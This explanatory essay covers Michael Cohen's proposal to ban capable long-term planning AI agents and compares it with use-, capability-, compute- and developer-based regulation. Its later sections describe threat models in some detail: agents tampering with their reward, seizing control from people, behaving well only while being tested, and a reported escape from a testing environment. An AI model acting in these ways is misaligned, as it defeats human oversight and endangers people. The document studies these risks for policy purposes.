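# Banning dangerous AI designs and keeping safer ones: proposals for an international standard

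## The proposal and the ideas behind it

A design-based rule for artificial intelligence applies to a system because of how its developers built or trained it, regardless of its use. Michael Cohen, a researcher who studies how very capable AI systems might escape human control, has argued since 2023 for an international standard of this kind. It would ban one family of algorithms, at least above some level of capability, and let developers work on others.

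Cohen, then a doctoral student in engineering science at Oxford, put the idea to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 25 January 2023. It was the first public session of the committee's inquiry into the governance of AI (*Oral evidence*, 2023). He had just told the members that superhuman AI, meaning AI that beats people at almost any task, could kill everyone. He saw a small chance of such a system within five years and some chance that it would take another sixty. Tracey Crouch, a Conservative member, said she had asked how to mitigate the risks and he seemed to be saying that nobody could. He answered that it was possible, because what he had described did not apply to all forms of AI.

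Crouch then asked how anyone could regulate something that experts cannot agree how to define. "I think AI is the wrong concept," Cohen replied. He said the risks came only from "a specific subclass of algorithms", and a rule could target "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world". He thought those terms were much easier to define than "artificial intelligence" and much better at separating good systems from bad ones. A regulator would not have to look inside a finished system to apply them, since the rule could be based on the design of the algorithm that produced it.

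Aaron Bell, another member, later asked whether worldwide regulation was realistic, and Cohen said that countries could target the dangerous designs "while leaving extraordinary economic value on the table through safer algorithms". He meant that this value would still be available, although leaving money on the table usually means forgoing it. The words "through safer algorithms" make little sense otherwise, and earlier in the session he had spoken of stopping the dangerous systems while "leaving open an enormous set of economically valuable forms of AI".

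### Prediction, planning and reward

Cohen told the committee that AI covers mainly prediction and planning, and he did not expect a catastrophe from systems that only predict. A predictor is trained to estimate something accurately, such as the next word in a sentence or the chance that a scan shows a tumour. A planner chooses actions for the results it expects them to have. A weather model forecasts rain without any tendency to bring it about, but a planning system with the goal of a dry harvest, and some means of affecting the weather, would act to prevent rain.

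To plan, a system needs a way of working out where an action leads. A *world model* does this job. It is a learned internal model that predicts what follows from an action, and it lets the system compare actions that it has never tried. (A planner of this sort therefore has a predictor inside it, and what matters is the use it makes of the predictions.) The *horizon* is how far ahead the consequences lie that developers train or build the system to take into account. In its simplest form the planner's rule of choice fits on one line: among the available plans, take the one with the highest expected value of

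r(1) + r(2) + … + r(H),

where r(t) is the score at step t, the expectation comes from the world model, and H is the horizon. If H is one or two, the system gains nothing by preparing the ground for later. If H is very large, a plan that scores badly for a long while and very well afterwards can come out on top, and it starts to pay to gather money, influence or security early on.

The scores often come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns to act in ways that raise a numerical reward. Cohen compared it with training a dog with treats. The dog learns to do whatever earns treats, which means doing what the trainer likes as long as the trainer holds the bag. A dog that finds the treat cupboard no longer needs the trainer, and a bear would probably take the bag by force. The same training method thus leads to completely different behaviour once the trainee can seize the supply,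 and Cohen expected that an AI much smarter than people could do so. It would then spend as much energy as it could on securing its hold over the reward, leaving none for people.

Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning who gave evidence by video at the same session, told of a dog in Paris in 1908 that was given steak for pulling a child out of the Seine. It was given steak again for rescuing a second child, and the rescues became so frequent that people investigated and found the dog was pushing children in. The reward was badly chosen, and a wiser owner could have changed what the dog had to do to earn it, but that would not work with Cohen's bear, which gets the food without meeting any terms. This helps explain why Cohen looked for a remedy in the choice of algorithm rather than in better instructions. When Katherine Fletcher, another member, suggested regulating an AI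 so that it knows it is "beholden to a higher master", Cohen said he was less confident that anyone could craft that sort of regulation.

His main example of a safer design was *imitation learning*, which trains a system to reproduce what humans do rather than to maximise a reward. Language models are first trained this way. In another UK Parliament transcript, a witness described the method as using data, often from humans, "to reconstruct what human thinking is". Cohen argued that an imitation of a person would not take over the world any more than that person would. Really good imitations could still be very valuable, because they could produce much of what people produce at far lower cost.

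Chatbots complicate this picture, because their developers use both methods. They first train the model to imitate human text and then adjust it by reinforcement learning, rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, a US policy organisation, in September 2024, Cohen called the result an "unholy hybrid". He said chatbots were technically reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones", because their capability came from imitation. He was judging the methods of 2024, and developers can change the mix. Because ordinary commercial products combine the two families of algorithm, the distinction between them would be awkward to write into law.

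### Why the rule would look at the design

Developers write the training procedure, which specifies the network's structure, the data, and the quantity that training should increase or decrease. Training then adjusts numerical weights, often billions of them, until the network performs well. No line in those weights states a goal or a belief, and engineers call such a system a black box. Cohen said that many practitioners expect the most capable models to be black boxes, and he thought that regulation that tries to see what a model is thinking was less likely to succeed. Other people can read the training procedure, however, because people wrote it.

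Some researchers are more hopeful about inspecting the inner workings of AI models. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, told the same inquiry that it was "a counsel of despair" to suppose that future models must be black boxes (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *The governance of artificial intelligence*, 2023). Cohen's proposal survives this objection for now, because it assumes only that inspection is too unreliable to be the only safeguard today, not that it will always be impossible.

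The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee accepted in its final report on the subject, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), that some models would stay opaque, and advised policymakers to "focus instead on interrogating and verifying their outputs". Cohen had warned against this approach in the hearing, saying that if the worry is a truly catastrophic act, "running it through a bunch of tests is not going to help much".

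Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different harms in mind. In the press release *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, explained the emphasis on outputs by pointing to bias. An auditor who runs enough CVs through a hiring model will see any bias in its outputs. But a system that plans for a distant goal and can recognise a test has a reason to behave well until the test is over. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that researchers might spend years tricking such systems into revealing themselves, with hundreds of papers showing that the technique works, and that it would then fail on the first system able to see through the trick.

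### The argument in five premises

Cohen was answering questions and did not set his case out formally. It needs five premises:

1. The catastrophic danger comes from an identifiable class of systems, those that plan over a long horizon using a learned world model.
2. Tests cannot clear a capable member of that class as safe.
3. A regulator can tell from how developers built a system whether it belongs to the class.
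4. The designs outside the class keep great economic value.
5. States that understood the danger would not race to build the forbidden systems.

*Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in April 2024, developed the idea. Cohen wrote it with the legal scholars Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They named the class long-term planning agents and proposed that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable ones and tightly control the resources needed to build them.

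The case for a ban depends on the claim that testing doesn't work for planning agents. If it did, a regulator could license these agents one at a time, and banning the whole class would be unnecessarily broad. But if tests fail and nobody can read the network either, the regulator can only judge a system by its design. The proposal therefore relies heavily on the claim that a system's design shows whether it belongs to the banned class. A developer who could pass off a long-horizon planner as a predictor, or build one from permitted parts, would evade the ban.

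Cohen has become more guarded about where the danger lies than he sounded in 2023. He told the Center for AI Policy that there could in theory be long-term planning agents that were "not only benign but magnificent", but nobody knows how to make them. The ban would therefore cover a class of systems in which no one can yet tell the safe from the deadly. Cohen accepts that it would catch some harmless systems too, and he would relax it as the science improves.

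His statement that the risks come only from one subclass is also too broad. It fits the risk that an AI system escapes human control, but not every catastrophe. In another submission to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Jess Whittlestone, of the think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and Richard Moulange, a Cambridge researcher, warned that people could use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons. An AI system that faithfully imitated an expert weapons chemist would never seize power on its own account, but it would still be very dangerous to release freely. A design-based rule would therefore need other rules alongside it, even if all five premises hold.

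The economic and political premises depend on each other. Governments will give up a technology more readily if the permitted substitute is nearly as good, so they will be more tempted to cheat if the safer designs perform poorly. Cohen likened the forbidden systems to a button that promises dominance and kills everyone, and his case for restraint depends on governments coming to share his view of the danger. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that a global regime for AI "may not be realistic nor desirable".

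### Osborne's advice: judge each application

Osborne agreed with Cohen that AI lacks an agreed definition, but drew a different lesson. He said the field includes many kinds of algorithm for many purposes, and intelligence itself is poorly understood, so he did not expect a unifying definition ever to emerge. Cohen proposed dropping the term and regulating with narrower ones, whereas Osborne wanted regulators to take each case "on its merits". Clark summed up Osborne's advice as governance based on applications. Under this use-based approach, the rule depends on what people do with a system, regardless of how its developers built it.

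Osborne wanted great caution before any AI helped decide on parole, with a human supervising the decisions and checking for illegal bias. He thought police use of facial recognition should be outlawed, though when members pressed him he said instead that they should at least consider a ban. Mind Foundry, the company he co-founded, was helping the Scottish police process case reports, which he considered a perfectly good use of AI. Closely related techniques can be harmless in one police use and harmful in another, and a rule about planning horizons would not distinguish between them. Osborne also recognised that people could evade a rule on AI by having a human rubber-stamp the machine's decisions and then claiming that no AI had decided anything.

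His approach is the better fit for harms of this sort. It works less well when a system can cause harm before it is applied to anything. Cohen suggested that a devious system might begin by copying its code to a machine that no one knows about. This could happen in the developer's own laboratory, before the system had a customer or a regulator of medicine or policing had a use to examine.

Osborne treated the two approaches as compatible. He had submitted written evidence jointly with Cohen, and he endorsed everything Cohen had said about black boxes and called the bleak scenario realistic. He also divided the governance of AI into normative questions, about which uses to allow, and technical ones, about how a system should work inside and what guarantees it should meet. Design-based rules could fall under the technical questions, although Osborne did not propose any that resembled Cohen's.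 The British government chose to regulate by use. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported that the government's March 2023 white paper set out to focus on "the use of AI rather than the technology itself".

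## What a rule can attach to: use, capability, computing power, developer or design

Statutes and proposals can cover an AI system because of its use, its design, its capabilities, the computing power used to train it, or the company that developed it. A capability-based rule applies because of what a system can do, whether or not anyone has used it that way. A compute-based rule applies when a developer trains a model with more than a set amount of compute, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). An entity-based rule applies to a company because of its size or spending, and covers whatever that company builds.

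Cohen told the committee that AI was the wrong concept to regulate, and the legal scholar Jonas Schuett reached much the same view in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2023). Schuett argued that a legal definition should cover the cases lawmakers are worried about and few others, let companies tell whether it covers them, and still work when the technology changes. He found that the existing definitions of AI failed the most important of these requirements. He advised lawmakers to name the sources of the risk instead: technical approaches such as reinforcement learning, applications such as facial recognition, or capabilities such as physically interacting with the world. His argument supports Cohen's case for dropping the word "AI", but it doesn't favour design over use, since Schuett accepted both as ways to set a law's scope.

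### Who is covered and what they must do

The feature that triggers a rule determines who must comply, but not what they must do. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer sorted duties by the stage at which the regulator steps in. A design standard prescribes the method or equipment, such as the thickness of a fire door. A performance standard prescribes a result, such as holding back a fire for half an hour, and lets the builder decide how to achieve it. A management-based rule requires the firm to study its own hazards, write a plan and follow it. Food-safety law does this when it requires a manufacturer to identify the points where contamination could enter.

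In their view, performance standards suit harms that an inspector can measure, and design standards suit industries whose firms are similar enough for one method to work for all of them. Management-based rules suit industries where firms differ and results are hard to measure. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, fit that description fairly well. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes this approach by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

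However, a management plan depends on the firm knowing how to control the hazard. A food company can plan for salmonella because it knows that heat kills the bacteria. If Cohen is right that nobody knows how to make a capable long-term planner safe, its developer cannot write an adequate plan. If tests cannot show that the system is safe either, a performance standard also fails, and the remaining option is to regulate the design.

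Cohen's proposal forbids one method and leaves the rest open. It is therefore less vulnerable to the usual complaint about design standards, that they freeze a technology by making everyone use one approved method. A more serious objection, from the tradition of technology-neutral law, is that when a law names a technique, a company can switch to another and do the same harm. The preamble to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation cites this risk of circumvention as the reason that the protection of people "should be technologically neutral and should not depend on the techniques used".

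Technology neutrality works well for data protection because a leaked medical record harms the patient whatever software leaked it. It works less well when lawmakers want to act before anyone is harmed and the technique used is their best warning of danger. The objection about circumvention still applies to Cohen's proposal, though, because a developer might build a long-horizon planner from permitted parts.

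### Use

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts most AI systems by use. It bans a few practices, including social scoring and the use of software to infer the emotions of pupils or employees (except for medical or safety reasons). "High-risk" uses in fields like hiring, credit, education and policing carry heavy duties, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Chatbot providers must make clear to people that they are talking to a machine, and most other uses carry no new duties. The bans took effect in February 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until August 2028.

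The best reason to regulate AI by use is that harm occurs in use, and existing regulators already understand that harm. A wrong answer from the same model does little damage in a pub quiz but can kill someone in a hospital, so a rule about the model itself would be too strict for the quiz or too lax for the hospital. Medicines regulators know what a wrong dose does, and banking regulators know what a bad loan book looks like before it fails. Both have inspectors and legal powers they can use without a theory of machine intelligence.

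Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, support part of this case. They trace a model's supply chain from the developer that trains it, through the "deployers" that adapt it for particular jobs, to the firm that uses it. Deployers customise the model in the settings where harm occurs, and users understand best what they will do with it. But the developer knows more about how the model fails, and commercial secrecy often keeps deployers and users from learning this. Some risks arise from how the system's parts interact and appear only when the user switches it on.

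Agents, which can act through tools and other software, are harder to regulate by use. The user sets the goal and the agent decides how to reach it, so it may do things that nobody foresaw. Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible, but they conclude that regulators also have to reach developers and deployers, and that supervision after the event becomes ineffective. A banking regulator, for example, can punish a bank for what its agent did, but cannot easily correct a tendency that a developer trained into the model before the bank bought it.

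A system can also get out of control before it has any users. In July 2026, a press release from the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, included a statement that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and reached systems it was never supposed to touch. The developer was OpenAI, and the system reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, then sought to add language on containing models to a federal bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

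Use-based rules do not cover research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, and the AI Act expressly excludes them. The July escape shows that a system can escape before it has a use, which is the order of events Cohen describes. The escape was not a catastrophe, and it does not show that a rule on planning horizons would have prevented it.

### Capability, and computing power as a stand-in

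*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the early case for regulating by capability. It proposed special rules for highly capable general-purpose models that could have dangerous abilities, such as enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon, mounting devastating cyberattacks or evading human control through deception. Such a rule covers a model that imitates a weapons chemist, which a ban on planners would allow. Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield contributed to the paper and later wrote the design-based proposal with Cohen, so at least some of the people behind that proposal have seen merit in both approaches.

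Anderljung and colleagues used the word "could" in their definition because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and many of the precautions they proposed have to start before anyone knows whether a model has those abilities. This makes the definition hard to apply, since the regulator has no measurement when it needs one. They acknowledged that the definition was not precise enough for a statute. They also left out narrow models, even dangerous ones, because they thought more targeted laws would suit them better. One example was a drug-discovery system that researchers had set to look for poisons, which found more than 40,000 candidate molecules.

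Their first suggestion was to pick out the models that matter by a very large amount of computing power, which a regulator can measure. The AI Act does this for general-purpose models. In addition to its tiers of use, it places extra duties on developers of models with "high-impact capabilities", and it presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as subject to the same duties. These developers must test their models, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

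For a language model, a common approximation of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of adjustable weights in the network and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens comes to about 6 × 10^24, just under the European line. With 400 billion weights and the same data, the total is about 3.6 × 10^25. That is over the European line but well short of the 10^26 that American bills and statutes tend to use. A developer can do this sum before training starts, which is the great attraction of the method. Nobody can say in advance whether the finished model will help a novice make a weapon.

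The number of training operations becomes a worse guide to a model's ability as methods improve. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, after 32 months a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations with about 6 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one and get much of its ability with a fraction of the compute.

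A training threshold also doesn't count computing done after training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, and showed that its accuracy rose with the time it spent. Running a language model takes roughly 2 × N operations per token. If the model with 400 billion weights works through a million tokens on one problem, it uses about 8 × 10^17 operations, less than a forty-millionth of the number used to train it. Its owner could run it a thousand times longer, or run a thousand copies side by side, without changing its training compute. Scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns, also lets it do more without adding to its training compute.

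Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argued that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for fixed thresholds to work. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended using compute more modestly, as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, but not to determine what developers must do. Hooker's objection is much stronger against a law that relies on the threshold alone than against one that uses it to choose which models to inspect. It also applies to Cohen's proposal, which restricts only planners above some level of capability and so needs a way to estimate capability before training, as do plans for a treaty that limits compute.

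### The developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House that year, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed regulating companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development, rather than particular models. Much of what could go wrong at such a company doesn't come from any one model. Its security may be too weak to keep out thieves, or its staff may give an unreleased system too much access to the company's computers. Regulating companies also avoids having to define when a revised model counts as a new one, which a law about models must do because firms revise their models all the time. It also spares small developers and university laboratories.

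Ball's draft statute would set national duties for developers and let states keep authority over uses and deployments. He was particularly worried about a patchwork of state rules on how developers design, train, test and release models. A state that adopted Cohen's ban would add to that patchwork, so Ball's concern is an argument for making any such rule at the national level or above.

American lawmakers usually measure a developer by its revenue. California's SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold for large developers. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) recorded that amendments had raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. A federal draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, used the same $500 million figure for its main duties, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption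 of state laws* (2026).

Revenue is a poor measure of danger in an industry where investors pay for the research. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a commentary, gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. It had raised over $3 billion and had no revenue, so under a revenue threshold it could have trained a very large model without telling anyone. Spending is a better test, but it also misses a small firm that downloads a powerful model with freely available weights and makes it more dangerous. Lawmakers can also regulate other businesses in the supply chain. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts SB 53, which places duties only on developers, with California's failed SB 1047, which would also have placed duties on auditors and suppliers of computing power.

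### The bills before Congress

Three bills on frontier AI were pending in the US Congress in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The oldest of these proposals is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Rep. Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte is not formally on the new version. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office says the July text selected models by compute, at more than 10^26 operations, and then ranked developers by revenue and AI spending. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and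 pay for a yearly audit. A higher tier would have to submit to continuous outside assessment. Under that text, a rich laboratory with no sales would fall outside both tiers but would still have to report serious incidents.

The government's emergency powers depended on a model's capability and conduct. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defined as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage in one incident. The bill listed evading the developer's control as one way a model could cause such harm. A developer would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, as the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* pointed out, but the government could act only if there was a risk of harm on that scale. The bill left the regulation of uses to the states, and design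 was the only one of the five targets it did not address.

The MONITOR Act, a licensing bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see it as formalizing the Trump administration's current practice. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress. In August five Democratic senators complained that the standards for judging a model's risk to national security were opaque (*Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, from the office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). Developers can look up a computing-power threshold for themselves, but the clarity of a capability rule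 depends on the tests the government publishes.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal deployment. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within the Commerce Department, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep humans meaningfully in charge of development. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. This provision is the closest of any in the three bills to Cohen's idea, because it regulates how a company develops its models. But it governs the pace of development and the role of humans in it, so a company could comply and still train a long-horizon planner. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

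### China's rules for particular technologies

China has gone further than the EU or the United States in writing separate rules for separate technologies. Its rules on recommendation algorithms date from March 2022, those on "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and similar material) from January 2023, and those on generative AI services from August 2023. These rules mostly apply to what a service does for the public, such as ranking posts or producing images, rather than how it is designed. The recommendation rules would apply whether a recommender learned by imitation or by reward. The generative AI rules exclude organisations that develop such systems without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover a dangerous model kept in a laboratory.

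One part of the Chinese system concerns design. Providers of recommendation services that can sway public opinion must file details with the authorities, including the type of algorithm and an assessment of it. A government can therefore make companies disclose, at least in outline, what kind of system they run. Neither China nor the EU has taken the further step of restricting a system because of its long-term planning. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats such planning as a matter of degree, so a rule restricting it would have to set a threshold.

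### One model under five rules

Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year on AI and trains a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. It sells the model as a tutor that marks schoolwork, as an agent that writes software, and as a security tester that breaks into clients' networks to find weak points. All three products run on the same weights, with different instructions and tools.

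The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into tiers by use. Tutoring software that evaluates what pupils have learned is on its high-risk list, but software that writes code or tests security is not. The Act's preamble also excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure. This ranking makes sense for preventing unfair marks but is backwards for preventing a catastrophe.

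A capability rule applies to what the weights can do, and the tutor's weights contain the same knowledge of how to break into a network as the security tester's. The tutor's instructions limit it to algebra, but a clever pupil may get round them, and a thief who steals the weights can ignore them. The regulator would therefore want the same tests and protection against theft for all three products. It would also have to test the model with the security tester's tools attached, because testing the tutor alone might not reveal the ability.

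The model's training compute is about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the EU's extra duties apply to it but the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, does not. This stays the same even if the security tester works on one network for a month. An entity-based rule like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would cover the company because of its spending, along with any unreleased successor on its own computers. It would probably not cover a start-up that licensed the weights and built a more aggressive security tester.

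To apply a design-based rule, the regulator needs the training record. Suppose the company first trained the model to imitate human text, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks that take several hundred steps, with a reward only at the end. The horizon H in the second stage is several hundred steps, and all three products are built on the resulting model. Whether they are banned depends on where the law sets the limit. If they are, the company could still sell a tutor built from the model as it was after the first stage. The design-based rule would let the company make that tutor as good as imitation allows, while a capability rule would give it a reason to sell schools a weaker one.

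## Why long-term planning agents are singled out

Cohen and colleagues define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to do more for a given goal over a long horizon. The goal can be anything, and reinforcement learning is only one way to build such an agent. Their argument starts, however, with reinforcement learners that plan over long horizons far better than people do. If developers tell such a system to maximise its reward and then at some point withhold the reward, it has a strong incentive "to take humans out of the loop, if it has the opportunity". People control the reward, so the system can get more by removing their control.

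They argue that long-term planners with other goals have the same incentive. A system planning a railway network over twenty years does worse by its own measure if somebody switches it off in the third year or gives it a different task, so it has a reason to prevent both. Cohen and colleagues referred only to "particular risks" from long-horizon reinforcement learners, which is more cautious than what Cohen said in Parliament.

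### The box and the camera

Cohen had worked out the reasoning about reward before he and Professor Osborne gave evidence to Parliament. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) studies an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. Its main example is a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. Engineers point a camera at the box, and a program reads the number and gives it to the agent as its reward. The example sets aside the problem of measuring how good the world is, as Cohen explained on the podcast Hear This Idea (*Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*), but something still goes wrong even with a perfect measurement.

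Everything the agent has seen fits two explanations of its reward. The reward may be the number on the box, or it may be the number that reaches the camera. A capable agent can test this by putting a piece of paper with a 1 written on it between the two. The box still shows 0.4, say, but the agent gets a reward of 1 because the engineers connected the reward to the camera. Only the camera explanation then fits. People may mean the reward to stand for a better world, but the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

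An agent that maximises reward would now try to keep a 1 in front of the camera permanently. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter explained why this would be deadly as well as useless. Asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling people might damage the camera, and the agent can always use more energy to make that a little less likely. It would therefore compete with people for "every joule of usable energy on Earth". Cohen and Hutter were already suggesting a ban on agents that use a lot of computing power to plan far ahead in places where people live.

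The argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up hypotheses about how its surroundings work, so the camera explanation will occur to it.
2. It understands what it stands to gain and lose by learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
4. The experiment that separates the two explanations costs it little reward.
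5. An agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, including control of its own reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a weaker opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

Without its assumptions about what an agent could achieve and whom it could beat, the argument implies only that the agent would cheat and get caught. People start with nearly all the world's resources and could have other AI systems on their side, so the agent would not be certain to win. The argument also doesn't apply to a chess program, which can only move pieces. Cohen pointed out in the interview that developers give such programs the rules of the game, whereas an agent in the real world must learn how its actions affect the world. That helps explain why he told Parliament to look for "a learned model of the world".

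The idea that a reinforcement learner would tamper with its reward is older. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) recounts an argument by the researchers Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau about a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. The agent gets a constant reward of 1 with the box and an average below 1 without it, so it uses the box. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds that Ring and Orseau thought an agent built to seek knowledge would not use the box consistently, because it may learn more from an unpredictable world than from a program it wrote itself. The incentive to tamper therefore depends partly on the goal. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) describes changes to the training objective that would remove this incentive. A long-term planner without this flaw may therefore be possible,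 as Cohen accepts.

### How far ahead the agent looks

The agent gives up nothing by using the delusion box, so it uses it however short its horizon is. Seizing a reward that people are guarding would take time and might fail. Suppose that an obedient agent receives a reward of 0.8 per step. If it tries to seize the reward, it receives nothing for 10 steps, then has a 0.9 chance of receiving 1 per step for the rest of its horizon and a 0.1 chance of receiving nothing. Over a horizon of H steps, the expected reward is 0.8 × H for obeying and 0.9 × (H − 10) for trying to seize the reward.

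| Horizon in steps | Value of obeying | Value of seizing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 50 | 40 | 36 |
| 90 | 72 | 72 |
| 100 | 80 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 891 |

Seizure yields more reward than obedience only over horizons longer than 90 steps. An agent with a horizon of 50 steps would stay obedient even if it understood its situation perfectly and cared only about reward. The best argument for a rule about horizons is that it doesn't require anyone to give the agent good values.

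But 90 steps is not a safe limit for every agent. If p is the chance of success and c is the number of unpaid steps, seizure pays when

H > p × c / (p − 0.8).

An agent that needs one unrewarded step instead of ten will find a takeover worthwhile over any horizon longer than 9 steps. If the chance of success falls to 0.82, the ten-step takeover needs a horizon of more than 410 steps, and at 0.8 or below it is never worthwhile. A weak agent can therefore plan centuries ahead without being dangerous, and the safe horizon shrinks as an agent becomes faster and more likely to succeed. This supports Cohen and colleagues' decision to restrict only sufficiently capable planners. It also means that a legislator could not set a permanent limit on the number of steps. A step might last a fraction of a second for a trading program and a day for a system that manages a warehouse.

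The result also depends on how much reward the agent gets for obeying. If an obedient agent received the full reward of 1 at every step, it would gain nothing by taking over. Developers could in principle give it that much, but a system learns nothing from a reward that never varies, so at some point they will withhold the full reward.

Many reinforcement-learning programs have no fixed horizon. Instead, they multiply a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor. With the same figures, seizure yields more total reward when γ^10 is greater than 8/9, or γ is above about 0.988. A common rule of thumb takes 1/(1 − γ) as the effective horizon, which here is about 85 steps, close to the 90 from the simpler calculation. Programmers choose γ before training begins, so for this kind of program there is at least a written record of the horizon.

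### Whether training produces a system that seeks reward

The reasoning so far assumes that the agent is trying to get reward. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, challenged that assumption in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that reinforcement learning makes the behaviour that earned reward more frequent, and that the trained network need not contain any concept of reward. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, repeats an example credited to Turner, of an AI that has learned to grab trash whenever it detects some near the centre of its view. The AI collects plenty of reward this way but has no reason to interfere with the machinery that delivers it.

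Turner's objection is weaker for a program that lists possible plans, predicts the reward from each and takes the best, because it chooses by predicted reward. The agent in the 2022 paper works this way. The objection is stronger for language models, in which reinforcement learning adjusts habits that the model mostly had already. Even then, it shows only that reward may not be the goal. One game-playing agent, rewarded for collecting a coin, learned to run to the right instead, because the coin had usually been there. A far more capable system that accidentally learned some other long-term goal would still be more likely to achieve it if nobody could correct the system.

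Ordinary behaviour does not show whether current training produces reward-seeking, so experiments are needed. When the grader (the automated process that scores a model's work) rewards the right thing, a model that does what its grader rewards behaves identically to one that does what its developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell the two apart. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one thing and developers or users who prefer the opposite, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the model follows the grader in both cases, its behaviour depends on what it believes about the grader.

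They first tested the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. They then applied it to successive versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

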